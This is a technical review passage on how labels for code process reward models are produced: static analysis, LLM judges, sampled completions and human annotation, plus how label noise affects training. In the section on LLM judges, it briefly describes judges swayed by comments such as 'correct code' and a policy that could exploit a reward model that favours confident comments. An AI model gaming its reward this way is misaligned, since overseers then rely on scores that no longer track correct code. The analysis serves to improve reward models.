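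Other systems limit how much the static part counts. *SLMFix* (2025), which trains a small model to repair programs, combines a pass-or-fail check with a score for similarity to a reference solution. As more programs in a batch pass the check, weight shifts from the check to the similarity score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) takes reward away from programs that pass their tests but trigger serious security warnings. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution whenever there are tests or another way to check the output.

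*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Yifan Zhang, 2025) instead proposes a reward for each step, intended for agents that edit existing projects. Its main term is the number of errors and warnings before a step minus the number after it. This term would mostly track unfinished blocks if it were applied to a program written line by line. If only syntax errors count, the eight lines of `second_largest` get −1, +1, −1, 0, +1, −1, +1 and 0. The faulty line 2 gets +1 because it gives the function a body, and the correct line 3 gets −1 because it opens a loop. The rewards sum to zero over the whole program, but they would be misleading as line labels.

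### How often the alarms are false

In static analysis, a "false positive" is an alarm about correct code. If that alarm is used as a training label, it becomes a false negative, because it marks correct code as incorrect. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that analysers simplify a program's behaviour to avoid missing bugs, and therefore warn about paths the program can never take.

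Du and colleagues studied 433 alarms for null pointers, out-of-range accesses and division by zero in Tencent's advertising software. Developers had judged 328 of them (76%) false. Du and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which more than 95% of null-pointer alarms were false in large projects such as the Linux kernel. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) reviewed 360 findings that had survived filtering and judged 22.2% of them false, a much lower rate.

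These figures give the share of alarms that are false, so they also give the share of negative labels that would be wrong if every alarm became a label. They come from large codebases, and the rate may be lower for short, self-contained functions. Better evidence is scarce. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found 43 papers that reported precision and only nine that reported how often sound code triggers an alarm. Analysers also miss bugs. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites an evaluation in which they missed most of the memory bugs in a benchmark.

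At Tencent, a method that combined static analysis with a language model filtered out 94% to 98% of the false alarms. If it had kept every real bug, 6% to 16% of the remaining alarms would be false. But labels filtered this way also depend on the language model's judgement.

### Labels that static analysis can supply

No published study appears to have trained a line-level PRM for code on static labels alone. The closest is *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026), which trained a PRM to detect security flaws in unfinished code. It lists static analysers among its sources, but the labelling procedure it describes relies mainly on comparing vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Each step is a block of code, usually ending at a blank line. Blocks changed by the repair are labelled vulnerable, as are functions that call the vulnerable function, and all other blocks are labelled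 secure.

Where no repaired version exists, every block gets the label of the whole function. In the datasets that Yu and colleagues examined, only 7% to 27% of the blocks in vulnerable examples were vulnerable, so this rule could mislabel most of the blocks in such a function. On SVEN, a small set of security flaws labelled by people, the trained PRM classified 72% of complete functions correctly, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. On unfinished code, Yu and colleagues scored the PRM against labels from their own procedure, so those results can't reveal the procedure's mistakes.

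For general correctness, static analysis can reliably supply only a few kinds of negative label. A prefix is unrecoverable if it contains a syntax error that no continuation can repair, or a type error in a finished statement when the language's compiler refuses to build programs with type errors. Completion sampling would also label these prefixes "incorrect", since every completion fails, but a static check does so without sampling 20 completions for each prefix. Linter warnings and most security alarms need confirmation before they can serve as negative labels, and the reported line may not be the faulty one. The absence of findings can't justify a positive label, as the faulty `second_largest` shows.

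## Labels from model judges and human annotators

A programmer who reads all of `second_largest` can see that 0 is the wrong starting value on line 2, an error no compiler would report. Researchers get labels of this kind by having people read the code or, far more cheaply, by asking a language model, called a *judge* in this role. They can ask a judge to find the faulty line without sampling any completions.

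### What the judge receives and returns

The judge may have to label every step or find only the first error. *Beyond the First Error* gives a reasoning model written rules for what counts as a correct step in a mathematical solution and has it label the steps one by one. *GenPRM* (2025) instead prompts the judge to analyse each paragraph of a solution, write Python code to check it, read the output, and return the index of the first paragraph with an error.

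A labeller can also use the judge's probabilities instead of its written answer. Gadetsky and colleagues put a marker for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and record the model's probability for that marker. An eight-line program has nine possible answers (a first error on any line, or none), and the marker probabilities give each one a score. They then train a PRM to find the positions that score highest. The PRM's accuracy at locating first errors was up to 15 percentage points higher than an ordinary judge's.

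For code, the labeller also decides what evidence to show the judge. The judge might see only the task and the program, or also a failed test with the input `[3, -1]`, the expected answer −1 and the actual answer 0. The judge can then trace the wrong value back to line 2. A reference solution would show the judge the right starting value, but could mislead it if the policy used a different algorithm.

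### How often a judge finds the faulty line

The best recent measurements come from *SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 809 real bugs from 750 Python projects. Each bug is in a single expression inside a function of about 35 lines. Four models had to name the faulty line, first from the function alone and then with the passing tests, the failing tests, the error messages and a version of the function rewritten to give every assignment its own variable name. The table shows the percentage of bugs for which each model's first answer was right.

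| Model | Function only | With tests and errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.4 | 78.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4 | 75.1 |
| Average over all runs | 50.0 | 82.0 |

Wrong numbers, such as the 0 on line 2, were about average in difficulty. The models found 50% of them from the function alone and 88% with tests. Conditions that were too broad or too narrow were the hardest to find, at 22% to 25% without tests and about 65% with them. Leaving `and x != best` off line 6 would be a bug of this type.

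The function-only figures probably understate how accurate a judge would be in PRM labelling, where it also has the task description. In a second dataset of 33 classic algorithms, the models scored 71% from the function alone and 72% with tests, perhaps because it is obvious what a sorting function should do. The figures also overstate accuracy in one respect, because every function contained a bug and the experiment therefore didn't measure how often a judge would find fault with a correct program.

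When a judge picks the wrong line as the faulty one, it mislabels two lines. It marks the faulty line correct (a false positive) and a sound line incorrect (a false negative). Suppose each 35-line function has one faulty line, and the judge picks one line per function and is right half the time. Only about 3% of its line labels are wrong, but half of its "incorrect" labels are. A judge can therefore have high per-line accuracy and still be poor at finding faults.

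The judges' stated confidence is a weak filter for wrong answers. With tests available, the models gave a confidence of at least 90% for 76% of their answers, and 84% of those were right. Discarding answers below 90% would remove only a third of the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues got a better signal by having the model rewrite the line it suspected and running the tests again. In their full system, the rewritten line made every test pass for 68% of first answers, and 94% of those were right.

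A successful patch shows that changing the line can repair the program, but a programmer might still locate the fault on another line. In `second_largest`, for example, a judge that labelled line 8 incorrect could replace it with `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` and pass every test.

Judges do worse on larger code. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) compared four models on HumanEval-Java, a set of short exercises, and on Defects4J, which contains bugs from real Java projects. All four were much less accurate on Defects4J. Without context such as a bug report, they struggled to name every faulty line, and their answers were less stable.

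### Comments, names and the apparent author

A judge reads everything in the program, including text that doesn't affect how it runs. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how such text affected judges' decisions about whether a program was correct. They took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem. They removed all comments, then made changes that didn't affect the programs' behaviour. The table gives their Python results for three judges. The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct programs the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of wrong programs it rejected.

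| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 / 60.8 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 63.2 / 81.3 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 |

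GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong programs even without any changes to them. Adding the comment "correct code" raised that to 49%. Claims of expertise had little effect, but a comment such as "I'm new to coding" made GPT-4o reject more programs, both correct and wrong. Random variable names made all three judges more lenient, although they make code harder to read. Having the judges write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove these effects.

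Half of the programs were correct, so a judge's overall accuracy is the average of the two numbers in its cell. That average stays between 67% and 74% throughout the table. The changes mainly make the judge more or less lenient, which reduces one type of wrong label but increases the other. If a policy comments its code confidently, a judge will give it more false positive labels. A PRM trained on those labels may learn to reward confident comments, which a policy could then exploit.

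The weakness isn't confined to these three judges, which are now old. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code unchanged and put misleading cues in the judge's instructions. The judge had to choose the better of two candidates. When the candidates were unit tests, a distracting cue cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Cues that happened to favour the right candidate raised accuracy, so a badly worded prompt can make a judge look better than it is. One general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time.

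Judges in both studies assessed complete candidates, so the numbers don't apply to judgments of single lines. With a single line, a judge has less text to assess, but a nearby comment may matter more.

### Why more votes help so little

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to take a vote among several, which works well if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

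Kohli recorded each judge's errors and calculated φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. A panel of k judges is then worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth 2.5, and no number of them could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Difficult items explained little of the shortfall. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different model families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

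Kohli found a similar correlation when judges chose between two responses, but did not test code review. Moon and colleagues found that the comment "correct code" pushed all three judges in the same direction, which suggests one way that errors on code could become correlated. Models also learn from much of the same public code, so they may share assumptions. If several of them assume that lists contain positive numbers, they will all accept line 2.

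For a fixed prefix, policy and set of tests, each sampled completion is a separate random draw, so the sampling error in a soft label shrinks as the number of completions, K, grows. Running one model judge many times also averages out the randomness in its verdicts, but any bias in those verdicts remains.

### Keeping only the labels that judges agree on

A labeller can discard every program on which the judges disagree, but this filter misses errors that all the judges share. In an invented example, each judge finds the faulty line in 80% of programs. One program in ten contains a bug that leads every judge to the same wrong line, so the filter keeps that program with a wrong label. On the other nine, the judges' mistakes are independent.

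| Judges that must agree | Programs kept | Kept programs with the wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 73% | 14% |
| 9 | 41% | 24% |

Using three judges improves the labels somewhat, but using nine makes them worse than using one, because the filter discards many correctly labelled programs but keeps every program on which all the judges make the same mistake. If the judges' errors were fully independent and spread over the other seven lines of an eight-line program, three judges would agree on a wrong line in fewer than one kept program in a thousand.

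*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known use of such a filter with results on code. Its pipeline labels steps with sampled completions and binary search, has several language models check the labels, and keeps only the steps where all the models agree on the location of the error. The paper applies this pipeline to two mathematics datasets, the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and the sampled labels from *Math-Shepherd*. With 400,000 training examples from each source, the filtered mixture gave a better mathematics PRM than either original dataset.

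They also trained a PRM for code. A language model wrote reasoning and programs for problems from TACO, APPS and CodeContests, and a language model then annotated them. The paper doesn't state whether the agreement filter applied to these labels. Both PRMs started from a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each PRM chose among eight programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, and the other two benchmarks are harder.

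| Benchmark | Single program | Majority vote | PRM trained on mathematics | PRM trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| MBPP+ | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.2 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 49.0 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two 32-billion-parameter models writing the programs. The mathematics PRM scored higher than the code PRM in eight of the twelve results overall, lower in two and the same in two. They conclude that PRMs generalise from mathematics to code.

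The result could also mean that the code labels were poor. The mathematics PRM differed from the code PRM in subject and, apparently, in its use of filtered labels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. A fairer test of the filter would be to train two PRMs on the same code, one with all the labels and one with only those the judges agreed on.

### How well people agree

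Human labels are the usual standard for checking automatic ones, but people also disagree about individual steps. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small labelling effort for programming problems, in which three of the researchers each spent 12 hours checking steps. Of the steps they checked, 836 were kept, about one for every two and a half minutes of work.

Their agreement was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance, kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each call 70% of steps correct, they would agree on 58% of steps by chance, so a kappa of 0.44 would mean they agreed on about 76%.

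Some of that disagreement may come from the definition of a correct step. One annotator of `second_largest` could mark only line 2 as incorrect, while another could also mark the lines that use its values. Both rules are reasonable. Clearer instructions could fix this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement that comes from an annotator overlooking a bug.

### Two trained PRMs against a method that runs the code

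Yu and colleagues collected these labels to test whether code generation needs a trained PRM at all. Their own method, Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS), has one language model do several jobs:

1. The model reasons about the problem and writes complete candidate programs.
2. The system runs each program on unit tests, which the model normally writes as well, and measures properties such as speed and complexity.
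3. The model reads the results, criticises the attempt and gives it a score.
4. The system averages that score with the measured results, keeps the three best attempts and has the model improve them, for up to five rounds.

For comparison, they fine-tuned two PRMs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, one on 13,644 labels written by GPT-4o and the other on the 836 human-checked steps. During the search, PRM calls replaced the calls in which the model criticised its own attempts, so every method could use the same number of calls. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on LBPP, a set of 162 difficult programming problems. It includes REx, an earlier method that repairs programs using test results.

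| Method | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with GPT-4o labels | 44.4 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| PRM with human-checked labels | 40.7 | 38.3 | 42.0 |
| REx | 43.2 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| ORPS | 48.4 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

The same Qwen model solved 40.1% of the problems with step-by-step reasoning and no search. It solved seven fewer problems with the GPT-4o-labelled PRM and 100 calls. One possible cause of the 14-problem decline from 44.4% to 35.8% is that a longer search finds more text that the PRM overrates. The human-labelled PRM's scores differ by at most six problems, which could easily be chance.

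At 100 calls, the human-labelled PRM solved ten more problems than the PRM with GPT-4o labels, with about one sixteenth as many labels. On CodeContests, it solved 9.9% of problems, compared with 4.9% for the GPT-4o-labelled PRM and 20.6% for ORPS. Careful labelling may therefore help more than having many labels, though two small PRMs are weak evidence for that.

Both sets of labels were for lines of reasoning text, not code. The experiment therefore didn't measure how accurately GPT-4o or a person would label line 2 of `second_largest`, or how useful a PRM trained on labels for lines of code would be. As with CodePRM's plan steps, even perfect labels on the reasoning would miss a bug that the model introduces only when it writes the code.

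### Are trained PRMs unnecessary?

Yu and colleagues conclude that a trained PRM is unnecessary, because a language model can already criticise its own work and test results keep that criticism accurate. They also argue that a trained PRM adds the work of labelling and introduces a learned score that can be wrong or exploited.

But ORPS and the PRMs differ in more than training, because ORPS also uses the results of running the program. In a separate comparison on LBPP, an untrained model that scored lines of reasoning reached 38.3% and a trained one 32.1%, while ORPS, which scores complete programs after running them, reached 59.9%. Without the execution results, ORPS fell to 43.8%, so most of its advantage seems to come from running the code. The researchers' view of training does get some support from a trained model that scored whole outcomes, which reached only 37.0%.

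Other studies have found trained PRMs useful for code. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the code PRM beat a majority vote in ten of twelve comparisons and the mathematics PRM did so in eleven. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) trained a PRM that treats each function as a step, and corrected noisy labels during training. With this PRM, the system solved 80.9% of problems on LiveCodeBench, more than OpenAI's o4-mini and the other selection methods in the comparison. Neither study compared its PRM with ORPS, so neither shows that a trained PRM beats a critic with test results.

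Zhang and colleagues note in *FunPRM* that each ORPS step is a full round of writing and running a program. ORPS therefore can't score the first four lines of an unfinished function, and every score requires a program run. It is a strong choice when tests are available and the aim is to find one good program, but it doesn't remove the need for a PRM that guides a policy line by line.

### Step rewards from a yes/no question

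Another way to avoid training a PRM is to use a judge's answers directly as rewards. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, ask a general-purpose model whether each step an agent takes made progress towards completing the task, and the model answers with a probability. They subtract the group of attempts' average probability from each step's probability, divide by the standard deviation and add the result to the step's advantage. The method needs no step labels or fine-tuning of the judge.

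They tested it on simulated household chores and online shopping, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Adding the step rewards to GRPO raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% on the household tasks and from 59.1% to 72.2% on the shopping tasks. The step rewards were available even when every attempt at a task failed, when GRPO alone has almost nothing to learn from.

In the shopping tasks, untrained agents often bought the wrong product, so the judge gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Rewards based on those scores would have taught the agent to keep searching. Fan and colleagues corrected this by comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches. A judge of code could cause a similar problem if it scored difficult but necessary lines, such as loop conditions, lower than harmless ones.

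The gains may not carry over to code. In both test environments, every action produces an observation, such as the contents of a fridge or a page of products, and the judge receives it before answering. It also receives the outcome of the whole attempt. A finished program can supply that outcome, but a line such as `best = second = 0` in an unfinished program produces no observation, so the judge would have to recognise the mistake from the line itself.

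## What wrong labels do to the reward model

A PRM learns from wrong labels in the same way as from right ones. Whether the errors average out or affect its scores depends on how they are distributed across the training data.

### What a model learns from flipped labels

Training adjusts the PRM to reduce its average error on the labels. With squared error, the loss on one prefix is (s − y)², where s is the PRM's score and y is the label, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Take a group of prefixes that look alike to the model, and suppose that a share m of them have the label 1. If the model gives them all the score s, its average loss is

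m(1 − s)² + (1 − m)s²

The derivative of the mean squared error with respect to the model's score s is 2(s − m), where m is the share of positive labels. The loss is lowest at s = m, so the model learns that share. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for hard labels, has its minimum at the same score.

Now let q be the true probability that a prefix in the group is correct. The labeller marks a share a of the correct prefixes "incorrect" (false negatives) and a share b of the incorrect ones "correct" (false positives). The positive labels then come from two sources, and the learned score is

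s = (1 − a)q + b(1 − q) = (1 − a − b)q + b

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the same formula for error rates that vary from case to case.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the score is 0.7q + 0.1. Suppose "correct" means free of faults and the model detects the bug in `second_largest`. It then scores line 1 at 0.80 instead of 1, and every later prefix at 0.10 instead of 0. The range of scores is narrower, but the drop is still at line 2. As long as a and b are constant and sum to less than 1, a prefix with a higher q gets a higher score. If they sum to 1, every prefix gets the same score, and if they sum to more than 1, the order reverses.

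Compressed scores can still disrupt search and ranking. A search procedure that abandons any prefix scoring below 0.9 would abandon all of them, because the maximum is now 0.80. Multiplying line scores can also rank a faulty program above a correct one. A correct 20-line program gets 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, while a three-line program with a fault on its last line gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.06. Using the lowest line score instead of the product avoids this.

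Noise also makes training less efficient. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated how it affects updates to a simple model that already has the ideal parameters, so any further update is a disturbance. If a step is correct with probability q and its label flips with probability f in either direction, the mean squared size of an update is proportional to (1 − 4f)q(1 − q) + f. For q = 0.9, this expression rises from 0.09 without noise to 0.22 at f = 0.2.

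Their experiments with PRMs for visual reasoning are consistent with this. Training on a random quarter of 565,000 solutions gave only moderately worse results than training on all of them. They also compared two quarters of the data with similar shares of "incorrect" labels, and the PRM did worse when trained on the one with more steps labelled "correct" because of a few lucky completions.

### Error rates that follow difficulty

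A constant error rate describes labels for code poorly. With hard labels and K = 20, the PRM learns the probability that at least one completion passes, 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, where p is the probability that a single completion passes. The table gives this probability for `second_largest` and for an invented hard problem, assuming perfect tests and a labeller that samples after every line.

| Prefix | Success probability p | Learned score |
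|---|---|---|
| `second_largest` after line 1 (sound) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| `second_largest` after line 7 (faulty) | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Hard problem, sound prefix | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Hard problem, faulty prefix | 0.002 | 0.04 |

If "correct" means free of faults, the easy problem has a = 0 and b = 0.64, and the hard one has a = 0.67 and b = 0.04. In each problem a + b is less than 1, so the sound prefix scores higher than the faulty one. But the faulty prefix of the easy problem scores 0.64, almost twice the 0.33 that the sound prefix of the hard problem scores.

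Menon and colleagues show that label noise can vary from case to case and still preserve the order of the cases. Roughly, their main condition is that labels are least reliable where the right answer is least certain, as when people label blurred images. Completion labels violate this condition because the first lines of a solution to a hard problem get some of the least reliable labels, even when a person has no doubt that those lines are sound.

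Program length has a similar effect. Suppose a policy writes each remaining line acceptably with probability 0.95. With ten lines to go, it completes a sound prefix 60% of the time, and 20 completions almost never all fail. With 60 lines to go, it succeeds 4.6% of the time, and in 39% of cases all 20 completions fail and the sound prefix is labelled incorrect. A PRM trained on these labels learns to score the openings of long programs too low.

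A label also depends on which policy completes the prefix. Dai and colleagues took training programs from four checkpoints, and the PRM's input doesn't identify the checkpoint that produced a label. If a sound prefix has p = 0.02 under an early checkpoint and 0.20 under a late one, its hard label is positive 33% of the time under the early checkpoint and 99% under the late one. If each supplies half the labels, the PRM learns the average, 0.66, which matches neither policy.

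*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as judges of complete answers in three domains. The models recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, but difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they recognised wrong ones. Labels from such judges would therefore have a higher false negative rate on harder problems.

The same pattern appears in trained mathematics PRMs. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. The PRM they trained on sampled labels reported an error in 9% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems and 46% of those to the hardest, Olympiad-level problems. For a PRM trained on human labels, the figures were 5% and 14%. Some increase is expected because solutions to harder problems are harder to judge, but the sampled labels made it much larger.

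### Comparing candidates, comparing problems

Best-of-N only compares programs written for the same problem, so noise that lowers all their scores by a similar amount doesn't change the ranking. Training a policy combines rewards from many problems, so a difference in score between an easy problem and a hard one can affect what the policy learns. Some algorithms subtract each problem's average reward first, which removes part of this difference.

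Noise therefore harms comparisons across problems more than comparisons within one. In the table, it reverses the order across problems but only narrows the gap within each one. Best-of-N, which compares candidates for the same problem, can still fail. After line 2 of `second_largest`, p is 0.50 but the learned score is 1.00, the same as for a correct line 2, so the score doesn't reveal the bug. The order can also reverse within one problem. If one candidate correctly starts a difficult algorithm (p = 0.02) and another incorrectly starts a simple one (p = 0.05), the incorrect start gets the higher score.

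A common measure of reward models, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), mixes these two abilities. It is the chance that a random correct item scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct and all ten score 1, while one answer to the second is correct and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, so the scores can't help choose between answers to the same question.

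Real measurements on code show a similar gap. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined predictors of whether a coding agent had failed to resolve a software issue. Over all issues, a score for the issue's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.92 without using any information about the attempt. Within a single issue, predictors that read the attempt reached only 0.60 to 0.61, while knowing which model made the attempt gave 0.72. These predictors aren't PRMs, but a PRM that had mostly learned difficulty would produce the same pattern. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) therefore also reports the AUROC within each problem, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect program.

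### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of label sources, though in mathematics rather than code. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from sampled completions, labels from a 72-billion-parameter judge, and the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They then measured how well each PRM chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well it located the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

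| Labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Locating errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled, their own | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must find the first error, and its accuracy on correct ones, where it must report no error. It is low if either accuracy is low, so a PRM that never reports an error scores 0.

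The PRM trained on the paper's own sampled labels was best at choosing solutions but well behind at locating errors. The PRM trained on human labels was best at locating errors and used the least data. The judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions as the sampling method, so comparing those two isolates the effect of the label source. The human labels covered different solutions, which makes their lead harder to interpret. The best-of-8 scores differ by only 1.6 points, and none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

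The two tests disagree partly because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. A PRM that detects the step gives the solution a low score, but best-of-8 counts choosing that solution as a success. When the researchers checked a sample of correct answers by hand, they found many with such steps, especially on harder problems.

### Drift towards predicting the final outcome

A developer who picks the PRM that does best at best-of-N may end up with one that mainly scores the final answer, which Zhang and colleagues call a "process-to-outcome shift". They looked for the lowest-scoring step in each solution, because that step most influences the overall score when a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. For four publicly available PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the last one in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these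 PRMs were often working like ORMs.

On the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% on average, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

Sampled labels probably encourage the drift even without this kind of selection. Nothing is left to complete after the last step, so its label is the outcome. Labels on earlier steps also depend on how the model happens to complete the solution. A PRM can therefore reduce its training error most reliably by learning to recognise a wrong final answer.

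The best rule for combining step scores depends on how the steps were labelled. With sampled labels, using only the last step's score worked better than multiplying the scores or taking the minimum, but the opposite was true with judge or human labels. Wang and colleagues found something similar for code on MBPP, where their PRM beat an ORM only when they counted just the last three lines.

With complete drift, a PRM would score lines 1 to 7 of `second_largest` high and `return second` low. It could still reject the program, which is all that best-of-N requires. But it wouldn't help a search procedure decide whether to continue after line 2, and it would direct a policy's training to the wrong line.

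### What carries over from mathematics

Sampled labels are probably at least as unreliable for locating errors in code, where a policy can often make up for a mistake in later lines without going back to change it.

The conflict between locating errors and choosing solutions may be milder, though, because a program that passes thorough tests is a good choice even if its code is strange. The conflict returns when tests are weak, because a PRM that lowers its score at line 2 of `second_largest` would lose credit for rejecting a program that passes.

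The sizes of the differences shouldn't be expected to carry over to code. Nobody appears to have published human labels for lines of code on the scale of those used in the comparison.

### Checks that reveal the damage

Developers can look for damage in several ways, and each has blind spots.

*First-error accuracy* compares the first line that scores below a chosen cut-off with the line that a person marked. A PRM that learned the hard labels for `second_largest` perfectly would score its eight lines 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.92, 0.64 and 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would report line 8, six lines after the marked line. A PRM that learned p perfectly would report line 2 with a cut-off of 0.6, line 3 with 0.45 and line 5 with 0.25. Developers therefore need to set the cut-off on separate data, and the test must include both correct and faulty programs.

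A reward model is *calibrated* if its scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the prefixes scoring 0.8 are correct. In the earlier example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, all the prefixes scoring 0.80 are actually correct, and all those scoring 0.10 are faulty. The same scores look perfectly calibrated when they are compared with the noisy labels.

*Best-of-N* measures something developers want and needs only tests. But it doesn't show whether the PRM lowered its score at the right line, and its results mean little unless they are compared with those of majority voting and an ORM. The tests should also be stronger than the ones used for labelling. Otherwise, a program with a bug that both sets of tests miss gets positive labels, and choosing it counts as a success.

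The least reliable check is accuracy on held-out labels from the same procedure that produced the training labels. Suppose two models are tested on equal numbers of the four prefixes in the table of learned scores. One detects every fault, while the other ignores the code and marks every prefix of the easy problem "correct" and every prefix of the hard problem "incorrect".

| Model | Agreement with held-out noisy labels | Agreement with the truth |
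|---|---|---|
| Detects every fault | 66% | 100% |
| Recognises only difficulty | 82% | 50% |

The useless model scores higher on the noisy test set, and a larger test set with the same kind of noise would only make that result more certain. PRLCoder's 76% accuracy comes from a noisy test set, since its held-out prefixes went through the same alteration procedure as its training data.

Having people check even a small test set helps. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained a PRM for models that write tests to expose bugs. They reviewed 450 automatic step labels by hand and changed 46 of them (10.2%). On the corrected set, the PRM was 77.1% accurate. The true error rate of the labels may be higher, because reviewers who see an existing label may be inclined to keep it.

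Summary measures can also miss large differences between PRMs. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) trained mathematics PRMs on four types of automatic label for the same 80,000 solutions. The AUROCs were almost identical, between 0.757 and 0.766, but scores on PRMBench, which tests for specific types of error, ranged from 38.8 with sampled labels to 60.7 with the best alternative.

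### Benchmarks for code

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public benchmark for code PRMs in which people have checked the labels on individual lines of policy-written programs. The nearest ones mostly evaluate reasoning about code:

- MR-Ben covers reasoning in seven domains, one of which is code, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).
- CodeRQ-Bench, introduced in *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), tests how well automatic evaluators judge the reasoning that models produce when they write code, summarise it or look for bugs.
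- LCB-RB contains 219 pairs of reasoning processes for programming problems, each with a sound one and a flawed one. A reward model has to prefer the sound one.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built LCB-RB from programs and reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o removed cases in which the program didn't follow the reasoning, then two of the researchers independently checked the rest. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, much higher than the 0.44 in the ORPS labelling effort.

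LCB-RB is difficult even for large models. GPT-4 Turbo chose the sound reasoning in 63.7% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 66.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Both scored over 98% on the code part of RewardBench, which compares finished answers. A model that judges finished code well may therefore still judge the reasoning behind it poorly. LCB-RB doesn't test whether a PRM can find the bug in `second_largest`, because code can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sound.

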